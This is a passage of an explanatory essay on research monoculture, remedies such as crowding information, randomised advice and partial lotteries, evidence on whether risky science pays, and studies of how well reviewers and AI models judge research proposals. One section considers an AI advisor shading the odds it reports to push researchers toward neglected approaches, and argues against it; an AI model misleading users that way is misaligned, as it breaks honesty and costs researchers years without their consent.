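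This happens because a firm that chooses second from a shared list gets the second-ranked candidate, along with any mistake in the ranking. With a private list, it would get an independent ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill, which may do better to hire one person, then meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates from scratch. The effect disappears if the shared algorithm is accurate enough.

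The loss also has a limit. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) studied a more general version of the model. They proved that when firms choose their advice selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best choice of advice would achieve. (The 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) They find this reassuring, but the bound still allows a loss of up to half the value, which would be a disaster for a research field.

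The guarantee also requires each source of advice to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. An advisor that systematically ranked excellent long shots below mediocre safe projects would break that condition, and the possible loss would grow with the bias.

When two firms hire from the same list, the second has to choose another candidate once the first has hired its top choice. Several laboratories can pursue the same idea, so those that share a list may all choose the same project. Some of that duplication is useful for checking results, but the hiring model probably still understates how much a shared list narrows a field.

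#### A shared advisor with many opinions

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less harmful than people have thought. They reject the common objection that it shuts more people out of jobs, since the number of jobs stays the same. They take more seriously the objections that a single algorithm loses the benefit of combining many opinions and that it tends to favour familiar candidates over uncertain ones. Both objections have force when the shared algorithm is only as good as each of the separate ones. A shared system that combined all the separate algorithms could do at least as well as they did, but it is unclear whether anyone could build one in practice.

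A combined system for research advice would need to report or act on disagreement among its internal judges, not just average their opinions. If one of its ten judges liked an idea and nine did not, the average would still be a rejection, and the system would advise all ten laboratories against the idea. If it could instead arrange for exactly one laboratory to try the idea, a good idea would succeed 30% of the time, compared with 26% under separate advisors. Coordination is the main advantage a shared advisor could have, because separate advisors can't know what the others have recommended.

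### Comparing the remedies

#### Telling researchers how crowded an approach is

The simplest remedy is for the advisor to tell each researcher the same honest odds as before and how many people are already working on each approach. Suppose the ten researchers ask one at a time, and each chooses the approach where she adds most to the field's chance of success. The seventh and ninth choose B and the other eight choose A, which is the best division of the field.

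Timing matters, though, because if the advisor told all ten at once that A was crowded and they all moved to B, the field's chance would fall to 19%. The advisor also needs to know what people are working on. Grant databases, trial registries and preprints cover some of this, but they miss recent plans. An advisor's own conversations would be more up to date, but using them could reveal one laboratory's unpublished ideas to its rivals.

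The larger difficulty is that the seventh researcher has to accept a 6% chance of solving the problem instead of 18%. Knowing about the crowding will persuade her to switch only if she cares about the field or if the rewards favour people who work on neglected approaches.

#### Varying suggestions at random

An advisor could instead send each researcher to B with a probability of 20%, without knowing what anyone else is doing. The field's chance of success would average 60.3%, which achieves about three-quarters of the gain from perfect coordination. Too much variation does harm, because if the advisor tossed a fair coin for each researcher, the chance would fall to 56.6%, lower than if everyone worked on A.

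A more detailed simulation is less favourable to randomness. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, modelled 100 research teams that each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to conduct a project. The value of each decision depends on several others. In each round, a team can copy a more successful colleague, try changing one decision, or ask an AI system about the 10 decisions it can help with.

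Fazelpour and colleagues compared three kinds of advice:

- **Uniform advice** gives every team the settings of the most successful team. It reduced the diversity of approaches by 25% on average. It helped when the ten AI-assisted decisions could be made almost separately from the rest and teams used it in moderation. Otherwise it did little good or made the final results worse, even where it had brought early gains.
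- **Randomised advice** gives each team the settings of a team picked from the top tenth. It helped in much the same conditions as uniform advice, although teams could use it more heavily before it did harm.
- **Personalised advice** tells each team which single change would most improve its own project. It helped across a wider range of problems and, when teams used it sparingly, preserved diversity or slightly increased it.

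Randomness failed on tightly connected problems because settings that suit one successful team may not suit another. A team that asks for advice it can't use loses a round in which it could have explored. So an advisor may do more for diversity by learning about a researcher's equipment, skills and data than by adding noise to its answers. But the simulated personal advisor always knew the best next change within its ten decisions, which no real advisor does. A version that sometimes made mistakes did slightly worse, but the general pattern was the same.

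#### Partial lotteries

Funders can vary which projects get tried without changing the advice. In a partial lottery, a funder rejects clearly weak proposals, may accept a few outstanding ones, and draws lots among the rest. A proposal that always scored just below the line would never win under a strict ranking. If the lottery funded a third of the middle group each year, it would have about a 70% chance of winning within three years.

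A lottery limits the damage from a shared error in scoring, and it is honest because every applicant knows how it works. Unlike the other remedies, it also gives money to the researcher on B. But it can fund only ideas that somebody has submitted. If an advisor has already persuaded the biologist to abandon her long shot, no funder will draw it. A lottery can therefore complement better advice but not replace it. A funder that used the same AI system to screen out weak proposals before the draw would also bring the shared error back.

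### May an advisor shade its odds?

None of these remedies changes the odds an advisor reports. An advisor could also get more people to explore by making neglected approaches sound better than they are, and economists have shown that hiding some information can benefit a group.

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, model people who arrive one after another and choose between two options. Each person wants the best result for herself, so if she can see what earlier people learned, she may never try an option that looks slightly worse. A planner who sees the earlier results can do better for the group by withholding them and only recommending an option. The planner sometimes recommends an option to learn more about it rather than because of what earlier results showed. People can't tell when this is happening, but following the recommendation is still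 in their interest on average.

Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, found a similar result for new products. The best system recommends a product to some users before it has good evidence, a practice they call "spamming". It does this rarely at first, then more often, and stops if the product looks bad enough.

An invented example shows why people would follow such advice. Suppose an advisor knows of 1,000 research methods. Earlier users have shown that 100 of them are worth 10 each. Nobody has tried the other 900, which are worth 2 on average. A researcher's usual method is worth 5. If the advisor discloses all this, nobody will try the 900. If it instead recommends the 100 proven methods together with 166 untested ones, without revealing which are which, a recommended method is worth just over 5 on average. A researcher who knows the policy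 therefore still has a reason to follow a recommendation, and some of the 166 may turn out to be excellent.

#### The honesty objection

This result gives little support to an advisor that reports false odds. The people in these models receive a recommendation and can know the policy behind it, but a researcher who receives a number takes it as the advisor's estimate for her project. If she then asks whether anyone has tried the method, the scheme works only if the advisor refuses to answer or lies, and OpenAI's rules would by default forbid even the refusal.

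The harm to the person misled can also be large. A researcher may lose two years, whereas a user who tries a disappointing product loses an evening or a little money. To move someone who cares only about her own success from A to B, the advisor would have to report B's chance of being viable as more than 60%, when it is really 20%. In 1,000 fields like the one in the example, misleading two researchers in each would produce about 27 extra solutions, but 2,000 people would lose two-thirds of their chance of solving the problem themselves, without having agreed to it.

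Once scientists learned that the advisor exaggerated, they would discount all its advice on long shots, even when its optimism was justified. Whoever set the amount of exaggeration would also be choosing how much risk thousands of scientists took, without those scientists knowing. A bad choice would harm every field at once, which is the same danger that monoculture poses.

A defender could answer that medicine already asks some people to take part in experiments for the benefit of others. Clinical trials assign patients to treatments at random, even though many would have preferred to choose. But the patients agree to this beforehand. An advisor could likewise ask researchers whether they want one suggestion in five to be a neglected approach, labelled as such and with its true odds. If all ten researchers agreed and acted on the suggestions, the field would have the same 60.3% chance as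 with random variation, less than one percentage point below the best division.

Many researchers would decline B, because an honest estimate of 6% is much less attractive than 18%. A funder could change that openly by making success on B worth three times as much to the researcher, or by protecting her salary if she fails. Whether this would be worth the money depends on how much higher the returns from risky projects are.

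## Do riskier research projects return more on average?

A funder that pays scientists to work on neglected approaches is betting that risky projects are worth more on average than safe ones. A few discoveries bring most of the value in science, and people often cite this to defend the bet. But outcomes could be just as unequal if the projects that look risky beforehand were worth no more on average than the others, or were worth less.

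Suppose a field carries out 1,000 projects, of which 800 look safe beforehand and 200 look risky. Ten become hits worth 100 each. Among the rest, half of the risky-looking projects are worth nothing, and the others are worth 1 each. The table shows three ways the hits could be divided between the two groups.

| Hits among the 800 safe-looking projects | Hits among the 200 risky-looking projects | Average value of a safe-looking project | Average value of a risky-looking project |
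|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.87 | 1.99 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.74 | 2.49 |

The ten hits account for about 53% of the total value in every row, so measuring only the inequality between projects would not distinguish the rows. In the top row, 1% of each group become hits, and the risky-looking projects are worth less on average because more of them fail. In the bottom row, the risky-looking projects produce hits more than twice as often as the safe-looking ones and are worth more on average. To find out which row describes a real field, somebody would have to sort projects by risk at the start and follow all of them, including those that produced nothing.

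### How unequal the outcomes are

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight datasets on inventions from companies and universities. The top 10% of inventions in each dataset earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that many failures are no reason to condemn a technology programme, and that a funder must often support a large number of projects to be fairly confident of a notable success. Even then, the total return is hard to predict because it depends so much on whether the portfolio includes one of the largest successes, so two funders with equally good judgment could have very different records.

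The value of patents is similarly concentrated. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* gives 1986 estimates that the top tenth of patents held 47% of the total value in Germany, 56% in the UK and 69% in France. The bottom half held 7%, 3% and 2%. Citation counts for scientific papers also vary enormously. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) reports that a life sciences paper from 1990 needed 94 citations to reach the top 5%. Papers in the bottom quarter typically have about three or fewer.

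These figures describe how projects turned out and give little information about how risky they looked at the start. A patent in the top tenth may have come from a risky project or from a routine improvement that happened to suit a large market.

### Long shots by independent inventors

*The return to independent invention* (Åstebro, 2003) comes closer to testing whether long shots pay, because its sample of 1,091 inventions by independent inventors includes the failures. Only 7–9% of the inventions reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, but six, or about one in 180 of the whole sample, returned more than 1,400%.

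Someone who had invested in the whole portfolio would have earned an average of 11.4% a year before tax, more than from a risk-free investment but less than the long-run return on high-risk securities or early-stage venture capital funds. So a set of projects can have a failure rate above 90% and a few very large successes, and still return less than other high-risk investments.

This calculation covers only the money that inventions earned for their backers. Customers and later inventors may have gained too, and in science most of the value of a discovery goes to other people. But venture-backed companies also benefit others, so it is unclear whether including these benefits would change the ranking.

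A long shot can also be a good investment because it is cheap to try, even if its success would be worth no more than a safer project's. *Basic statistics on the success rate and profits for independent inventors* (1998), an earlier survey by Åstebro, found that independent inventions were four to eight times less likely to reach the market than those of established firms. The successful ones brought gains close to those of the firms' inventions but cost about an eighth as much to develop. If failed inventions were equally cheap, eight independent attempts would cost as much as one by a firm and produce one to two times as many successes.

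Inventors may also accept poor odds because they enjoy the chance of a huge win. *Skewness Seeking*, a laboratory experiment by Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto, found that students and executives made riskier choices when a lottery offered a small chance of an unusually large prize. This is the opposite of the caution that Gross and Bergstrom's model predicts for academic scientists. Many of the inventors whose assessors told them to quit also carried on, so an advisor can't assume that everyone who consults it is too timid.

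### Why novelty and risk differ

Returns are harder to measure in science, partly because many studies use a project's novelty as a measure of its risk. But a novel project can be likely to succeed, and a risky one can be unoriginal. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives examples of both. The bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers was novel, but Marshall and Warren could test it fairly directly by looking for the bacteria in patients. The scientists who set out to make insulin with the new gene-splicing methods of the 1970s already had the basic technique, but the work might have proved too difficult or a rival team might have finished first.

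High-value research is not always high-risk. When the Human Genome Project began, earlier advances in sequencing had made success very likely, and everyone expected the results to be extremely useful. Azoulay and Greenblatt assume in their study that riskier research tends to be more important when it succeeds, but they acknowledge that there is little evidence of a trade-off between risk and return like the one in financial markets.

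Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) review research on unusual papers in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* and find mixed results. In one study they describe, papers that cited a combination of journals nobody had cited together before received more citations on average than other papers. Their citation counts also varied more, with more of them among both the most cited and the least cited. They took longer to become highly cited, so an evaluator who counted citations after two or three years could have missed their value.

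Other studies suggest otherwise. Chemists who explored unstudied links were more likely to have a high impact but also more likely to fail, and their expected rewards were lower than if they had taken safer paths. Another study found that the impact of researchers' work falls steeply as they move further from their previous work, and that this penalty seems to have grown. A third found that the most cited papers are mostly conventional, with a small unusual element. These results give little support for an advisor that rewards ideas simply for being as strange as possible.

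Studies of published papers also leave out projects that produced no paper, which can make risky work look better than it is. Suppose novel papers are worth 50% more than ordinary ones, but only half of novel projects lead to a paper, compared with 90% of ordinary projects. If an ordinary paper is worth 1 and a project without a paper is worth 0, the average novel project is worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the average ordinary project is worth 0.9. Comparing only the papers would wrongly favor starting novel projects.

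### Scientists with more freedom to fail

In 1980 Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a grant to cover three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but strongly recommended that he drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the DNA he introduced had almost no chance of finding the matching sequence in the cell. NIH gave him the grant anyway, and he put nearly all his effort into the third project. When he applied for a renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

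Capecchi took what he called a big gamble. His funding would have ended if he had not found strong evidence in time. His story is one success chosen in hindsight, so Azoulay and colleagues looked for a larger comparison. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, funds people instead of specific projects. At the time of the study, HHMI appointments typically lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and scientists whose appointments ended received two more years of support. NIH grants usually lasted three to five years, paid for a defined project and were hard to renew after a failure.

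Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 early-career prize winners, who depended on NIH and similar funders. They excluded people in either group who had no good match, which left 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI investigators and compared how each group's output changed over time.

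By this estimate, an HHMI appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers, 55% more papers in the top 5% by citations and 97% more in the top 1%. The gains took four or five years to appear. HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as papers that did worse than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. The subjects of their papers changed more too, which suggests they were exploring.

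These figures imply that the share of papers reaching the top 1% rose by about 42% (1.97 ÷ 1.39 = 1.42). If such papers are worth far more than ordinary ones, the average value of a paper probably rose too. The evidence that each paper became riskier is weaker, because the number of flops grew by about as much as the number of papers. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different statistical methods.

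The largest uncertainty is whether HHMI caused the improvement or chose people who were about to improve. The institute looks for scientists with exceptional promise, and its selection panels may notice things that do not appear in a publication record. The Nintil blog post *HHMI and NIH* calls the reported effect "perhaps too good to be true". Azoulay and colleagues argue that skill at spotting rising stars would not explain the extra flops, but they accept that a panel might be good at choosing people who are about to explore.

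HHMI investigators also had generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding. Even if HHMI caused the whole effect, the comparison can't show how much came from riskier projects rather than extra money, expert feedback or better students. It is more direct evidence for giving excellent scientists time and freedom than for telling any particular scientist to choose a long shot.

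### The penalty for risk when NIH renews grants

Azoulay and Greenblatt asked whether NIH is less likely to renew a grant if the scientist took more risks with it. They studied 103,164 cycles of NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015, and NIH renewed 45.2% of them. The study measured risk in four ways, using the papers from each grant:

- **Extreme outcomes:** the gap between the citation ranks of the most and least cited papers.
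- **Disruption:** how far later papers cited the grant's most disruptive paper without also citing the work it built on.
- **Pivoting:** the share of topic combinations that were new to the scientist in the previous five years.
- **Standing out:** the share of topic combinations that did not appear in the grant proposals of other NIH-funded scientists in the same area.

The table gives the difference in renewal rates, in percentage points, between grants at each end of the scale and those in the middle.

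| Measure of risk | Lowest tenth of the scale | Highest tenth of the scale | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

In relative terms, the riskiest grants were 20.5% less likely than the safest to win renewal on the first measure, and 24.4%, 15.2% and 9.5% less likely on the others. The pattern held across NIH's institutes and stayed fairly stable over time. On all four measures, more than half of the gap comes from the advantage of the safest grants, so NIH seems to reward unusually safe work somewhat more than it punishes unusually risky work. The most disruptive grants did better than slightly less disruptive ones.

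By contrast, NIH renewed grants at higher rates when they were more novel, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty as the share of topic combinations that had first appeared anywhere in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. A scientist who joins a fashionable new field may be doing novel work without taking much risk.

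#### Whether the penalty is too large

Penalizing risk would make sense if riskier projects were worth less. To test this, Azoulay and Greenblatt counted how often patents cited papers from the grants that NIH renewed. Riskier grants had more patent citations on all four measures. For extreme outcomes, the result reversed once the analysis accounted for how productive the first grant had been.

The reasoning behind this test comes from the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination. If reviewers hold risky projects to a higher standard, the risky projects that pass should do better than the safe ones that pass. But risky projects can also do better under an equal standard. Suppose reviewers renew every project with an expected value of at least 5. Three safe projects have expected values of 4, 5 and 6, and three risky ones have expected values of 1, 5 and 9. The renewed safe projects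 average 5.5 and the renewed risky ones average 7. To show bias, a researcher would need to compare the risky and safe projects that only just passed.

Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty tended to be larger for scientists with their first major grant and, on the pivoting and standing-out measures, for more novel research. They also think funders should be more tolerant in these cases, because little is known about the work's value and trying it could reveal a great deal. This is a good argument for a small first grant but a weaker one for a large grant, since an evaluator with little evidence about a newcomer's ambitious claim also has good reason to shrink it further toward the average.

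Azoulay and Greenblatt concede that some penalty for risky projects may be deserved. Scientists can be overconfident about their own projects, and a higher bar may benefit society by screening out projects that would fail without teaching anyone anything. Public funders also have to show politicians steady results. But they conclude that the penalty may be excessive, especially in new fields.

The study also has to infer risk from what scientists published. A large gap between a grant's best and worst papers could mean that the scientist took a risk, or that some of the work was poor. A revised abstract of *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* defines risk taking as a choice made before the results are known, but it lists the same four measures. Pivoting and standing out fit this definition best because they depend on the topics a scientist chose, and they also show the smallest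 penalties.

The data exclude proposals that NIH never funded and projects that produced no papers. If NIH also rejects risky proposals at the first application, the true penalty is larger than these figures. If many risky projects produced nothing, the patent results overstate the return to risk.

### How reviewers respond to very novel ideas

Reviewers' scores of research proposals can show whether novel ideas face resistance before there are any results. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 medical researchers 15 of 150 proposals about diseases of the hormone system. Reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what other reviewers thought, which produced 2,130 scores.

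The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's topic combinations that had never appeared in the biomedical literature. In their main estimate, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points below the least novel. Scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty came from the most novel fifth of proposals. This may help explain why NIH appeared to reward novelty, since a topic combination that other scientists have used for a year or two is less strange than one nobody has used.

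Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point across the full range of closeness. Because Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random, they could be confident that closeness caused the lower scores. They could not assign novelty at random, so they adjusted for other differences between proposals, such as the author's publication record. This part of the analysis used only the 689 scores of proposals from the school's own researchers.

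The researchers think reviewers misjudge very novel work because they interpret it using knowledge that doesn't apply. But they did not track the projects' outcomes, and they could not rule out that very novel proposals are worth less on average. So an AI advisor that gave these proposals low scores might be repeating the reviewers' mistake, or it might be right.

Later studies have found similar penalties at other funders, but they have the same difficulty. Franzoni and Veugelers describe ten years of decisions at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after panels discussed them, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than others with the same score. This was a relative reduction of roughly 7–9% from the average success rate of 21.4%. At the European Research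 Council, which aims to support high-risk research, applicants with a record of very novel papers were also at a disadvantage. Unsuccessful junior applicants then did less novel work, perhaps because they planned to apply again with something safer.

### Results from high-risk funding schemes

Funders have set up special schemes to counter this caution, but most are small. NIH made 106 awards in its high-risk programmes in 2021, equal to 1.4% of the number of standard grants that year. In November 2025, it announced 56 new awards worth over $179 million (NIH, 2025).

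One of the most informative recent evaluations is of 1000 Ideas, which the Austrian Science Fund has run since 2019. The scheme offers €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years, hides applicants' names from reviewers and uses a partial lottery. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) evaluated it in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, and Vingre summarised the findings in *Funding high-risk research*. The projects' citation results varied significantly more than those from the fund's ordinary grants. About a quarter of the scientists said their projects had missed their original aims, but most had no difficulty publishing something useful, such as a new method or an unexpected finding.

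The wider spread suggests that the scheme attracted riskier work. It does not show that this work was worth more on average, since a wider spread can come from more failures, more hits or both. Only about a quarter of the projects missed their aims, so most were also much safer than the biologist's 3% long shot. The experience of the scientists whose projects failed is more encouraging for her, because it suggests that a researcher can get something publishable out of a small, short grant even when the project fails.

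Some funders instead let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest of the panel, an approach known as a golden ticket. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has done this since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang compared ways of choosing a few more papers to accept, judging the choices by later citations.

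Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer worked about as well as a lottery. Choosing those with the highest average scores did better, by 7.75 percentile points. Papers on which reviewers disagreed most had no clear advantage over a random draw. So if disagreement among experts indicates risk, the riskier papers here did not clearly return more on average.

Wang's measure could hide the successes that a golden ticket is meant to find. On a percentile scale, a paper that beats 99.9% of others scores only 0.9 points higher than one that beats 99%, although it may have many times the influence. The papers were also finished work, and no reviewer had a real golden ticket. A reviewer who can use only one may choose more carefully than a formula that selects for high scores.

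Wang describes research on ARPA-E, a US agency for energy technology whose programme directors choose projects themselves. The directors tended to pick proposals that divided reviewers, and the resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term. This weakens the case for avoiding disputed projects, but it does not show that they return more.

### Whether scientists try too few long shots

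Even if risky projects return more on average, it doesn't follow that science needs more of them. A funder considering one more long shot needs to know whether it would be worth more than the safe project it would replace. The next long shot could be much worse than the average one if funders already support the most promising ones, or better than those already under way if caution has kept excellent ones out.

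The best evidence that too few scientists take risks comes from biomedical research that depends on competitive grants. Reviewers give the most novel ideas lower scores, NIH renews risky grants less often, and the risky grants it does renew tend to be more useful to inventors. In a survey of researchers funded by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme, 78% said they would change their research a great deal if grant agencies did not constrain them. Some said they would choose more ambitious work or hypotheses that others think are unlikely to succeed. The survey shows that funding affects which projects scientists choose, but not that their preferred projects would be worth more.

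Together, these findings suggest that grant-funded biomedical science probably has too few long shots, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many more it should have. The evidence that research in general has too few is much weaker. The returns to independent inventors, who face no review panel and can spend their own money on their ideas, suggest that they may try too many long shots.

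An advisor should therefore not raise its estimate of a project's value just because the project looks risky, nor should it treat risk as a fault, as some grant panels seem to. If the biologist depends on NIH grants, the advisor can tell her that the renewal rate for the riskiest work has been 4 to 11 percentage points lower than for the safest. That is a disadvantage for her career, but it doesn't affect whether her protein would help patients.

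The average return also matters less if someone can tell good long shots from bad ones. Åstebro found that an investor could have identified in advance some classes of invention that earned significantly more than the whole portfolio's 11.4% return.

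## Can experts or AI systems pick winners in advance?

The average return on long shots would matter less to the biologist if her advisor had discrimination, the ability to tell better projects from worse ones. An advisor without it can be calibrated only by giving every project the base rate, so it would estimate 3% for both the best and the worst long shot in her field.

Researchers often measure discrimination by showing a judge two projects and counting how often the judge picks the better one. Guessing scores 50%. To see what a higher score is worth, suppose again that the true values of projects follow a normal distribution with a mean and spread of 1, and that the judge's errors are also normal. If *r* is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the true values, then

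share of pairs ranked correctly = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

The judge's estimates should get a weight *w* of *r*². Of 20 projects, the one the judge rates highest has an average true value of about 1 + 1.87*r*.

| Pairs ranked correctly | Weight *w* | Average true value of the best-looking of 20 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 54% | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 65% | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 77% | 0.56 | 2.4 |
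| 100% | 1 | 2.9 |

The biologist's own estimates, which have a noise spread of 2, would rank about 65% of pairs correctly. A judge who ranks 60% correctly is still worth consulting, but an advisor should shrink that judge's estimates by nine-tenths. These figures assume a field without heavy tails. Where a few hits bring most of the value, recognising those hits matters more than overall accuracy.

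### Peer reviewers

Li and Agha (2015) compared the review scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants with what the grants produced. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, they found that grants scoring one standard deviation below the average for funded grants received 15% fewer citations. These grants also led to 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the work.

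*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, the range in which NIH has to decide whom to fund. Choosing the better-scored of two such grants would pick the more productive one only about 54% of the time. The little predictive power the scores had came from the top 2%. *Research Funding*, an essay in favour of partial lotteries, cites two smaller NIH studies, one of more than 400 renewals and one of 1,492 grants, that also found scores to be poor predictors.

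Both analyses can be right, because reviewers may separate excellent proposals from mediocre ones and still be unable to rank the many good ones in between. Their success with the top 2% may partly reflect fame, since well-known scientists tend to get both high scores and citations. But the data leave out proposals that NIH rejected, so reviewers may be better at recognising hopeless ideas than these figures suggest.

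### AI judges and flawed research plans

Ho and colleagues tested whether AI models can recognise a research plan whose experiments could not properly test its hypothesis. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and kept a small set whose reviewers largely agreed on whether the methods were sound. An AI model then reduced each paper to its hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 strong and 458 weak.

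Twelve models classified every proposal. With an ordinary prompt, they approved on average 92% of the strong proposals, but also 74% of the weak ones. With a sceptical prompt to assume that a proposal was weak unless the idea and design were clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the weak proposals, but also only 36% of the strong ones.

| Model | Weak proposals approved, ordinary prompt | Strong proposals approved, ordinary prompt | Weak proposals approved, sceptical prompt | Strong proposals approved, sceptical prompt |
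|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 74% | 92% | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 95% | 6% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 11% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 98% | 24% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 97% | 28% | 66% |

If half the proposals had been weak, the average model would have been right 59% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the sceptical one. The models made about as many mistakes with the sceptical prompt, but different ones.

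Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, however, gained 7 to 10 percentage points on this measure. Three models got much worse, including GPT-5.4, which had been the most accurate with the ordinary prompt but now rejected everything. The other five changed by less than four points.

Even the four exceptions probably did not become better judges. Signal detection theory treats a judge as giving each proposal an internal score and approving those above a threshold. It measures how well the judge separates strong proposals from weak ones by *d*′, the gap between their average scores in standard deviations. Moving the threshold does not change *d*′. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, *d*′ fell from about 1.3 with the ordinary prompt to 1.0 with the sceptical one for Opus 4.6, and from 1.2 to 1.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. It did not rise for the other two.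 All four models had been approving almost everything, so a higher threshold removed more mistakes than it added.

The direction of a model's bias affects how informative its verdict is. Opus 4.6 seldom rejected proposals with the ordinary prompt, but about 88% of those it rejected were weak, compared with 42% of the whole set. Its approval was much less informative, raising the chance that a proposal was strong from 58% to 65%. With the sceptical prompt, more than half of the proposals that the average model rejected were strong. Researchers should therefore take an objection seriously when it comes from a model that seldom rejects proposals, but should not drop an idea because a model prompted to be sceptical rejected it.

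The conference reviewers had seen each paper's results, which may have influenced their view of its methods. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound. Even ScholarEval, an AI system that consults related papers, approved 66% of the weak proposals with a strict cut-off.

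The models could detect badly flawed methods, though. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiments into 100 strong proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Such an advisor could save the biologist from a blatant design error. But a sound experiment can still find nothing, so a good mark for soundness is no reason to raise her 3%.

### Matching the judgment of scientists

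*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested newer models on a less clear-cut task, predicting which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and ten researchers scored them. The researchers at first agreed with one another only 53% of the time, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Transcripts of those discussions show why research judgment is hard to measure. In 23% of disagreements, the main cause was that the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

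Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, favoured it 60% of the time. The other 18, including the recent Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, were not distinguishable from guessing.

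The 60% may be partly due to the optimizer's curse. On 92 pairs, random guessing typically scores about 5 percentage points above or below 50%, and the highest score among 19 independent guessers would average about 60%. There is some further evidence that Fable 5 was not just lucky. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it put more effort into reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

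Reversing the order of the same two proposals changed many models' answers, shifting the probabilities they gave by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to the question a proposal was meant to answer, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, although this comparison covered only 18 pairs. An advisor could similarly overrate an idea because it fits the wording of the biologist's request.

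Some of the models may have had useful information that they did not use. When Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal was more novel, the answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. But the models gave novelty little or no weight in their overall choices. They relied mainly on their judgments of which project was more important, which predicted the researchers' preferences poorly.

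#### What thousands of scientists preferred

Ten AI safety researchers may not be typical of scientists. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected usable ratings from 5,259 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. They gave 26 AI models the central puzzle from each scientist's own recent paper and asked for hypotheses. Each scientist then rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true some of these hypotheses were, and how willing they would be to pursue them.

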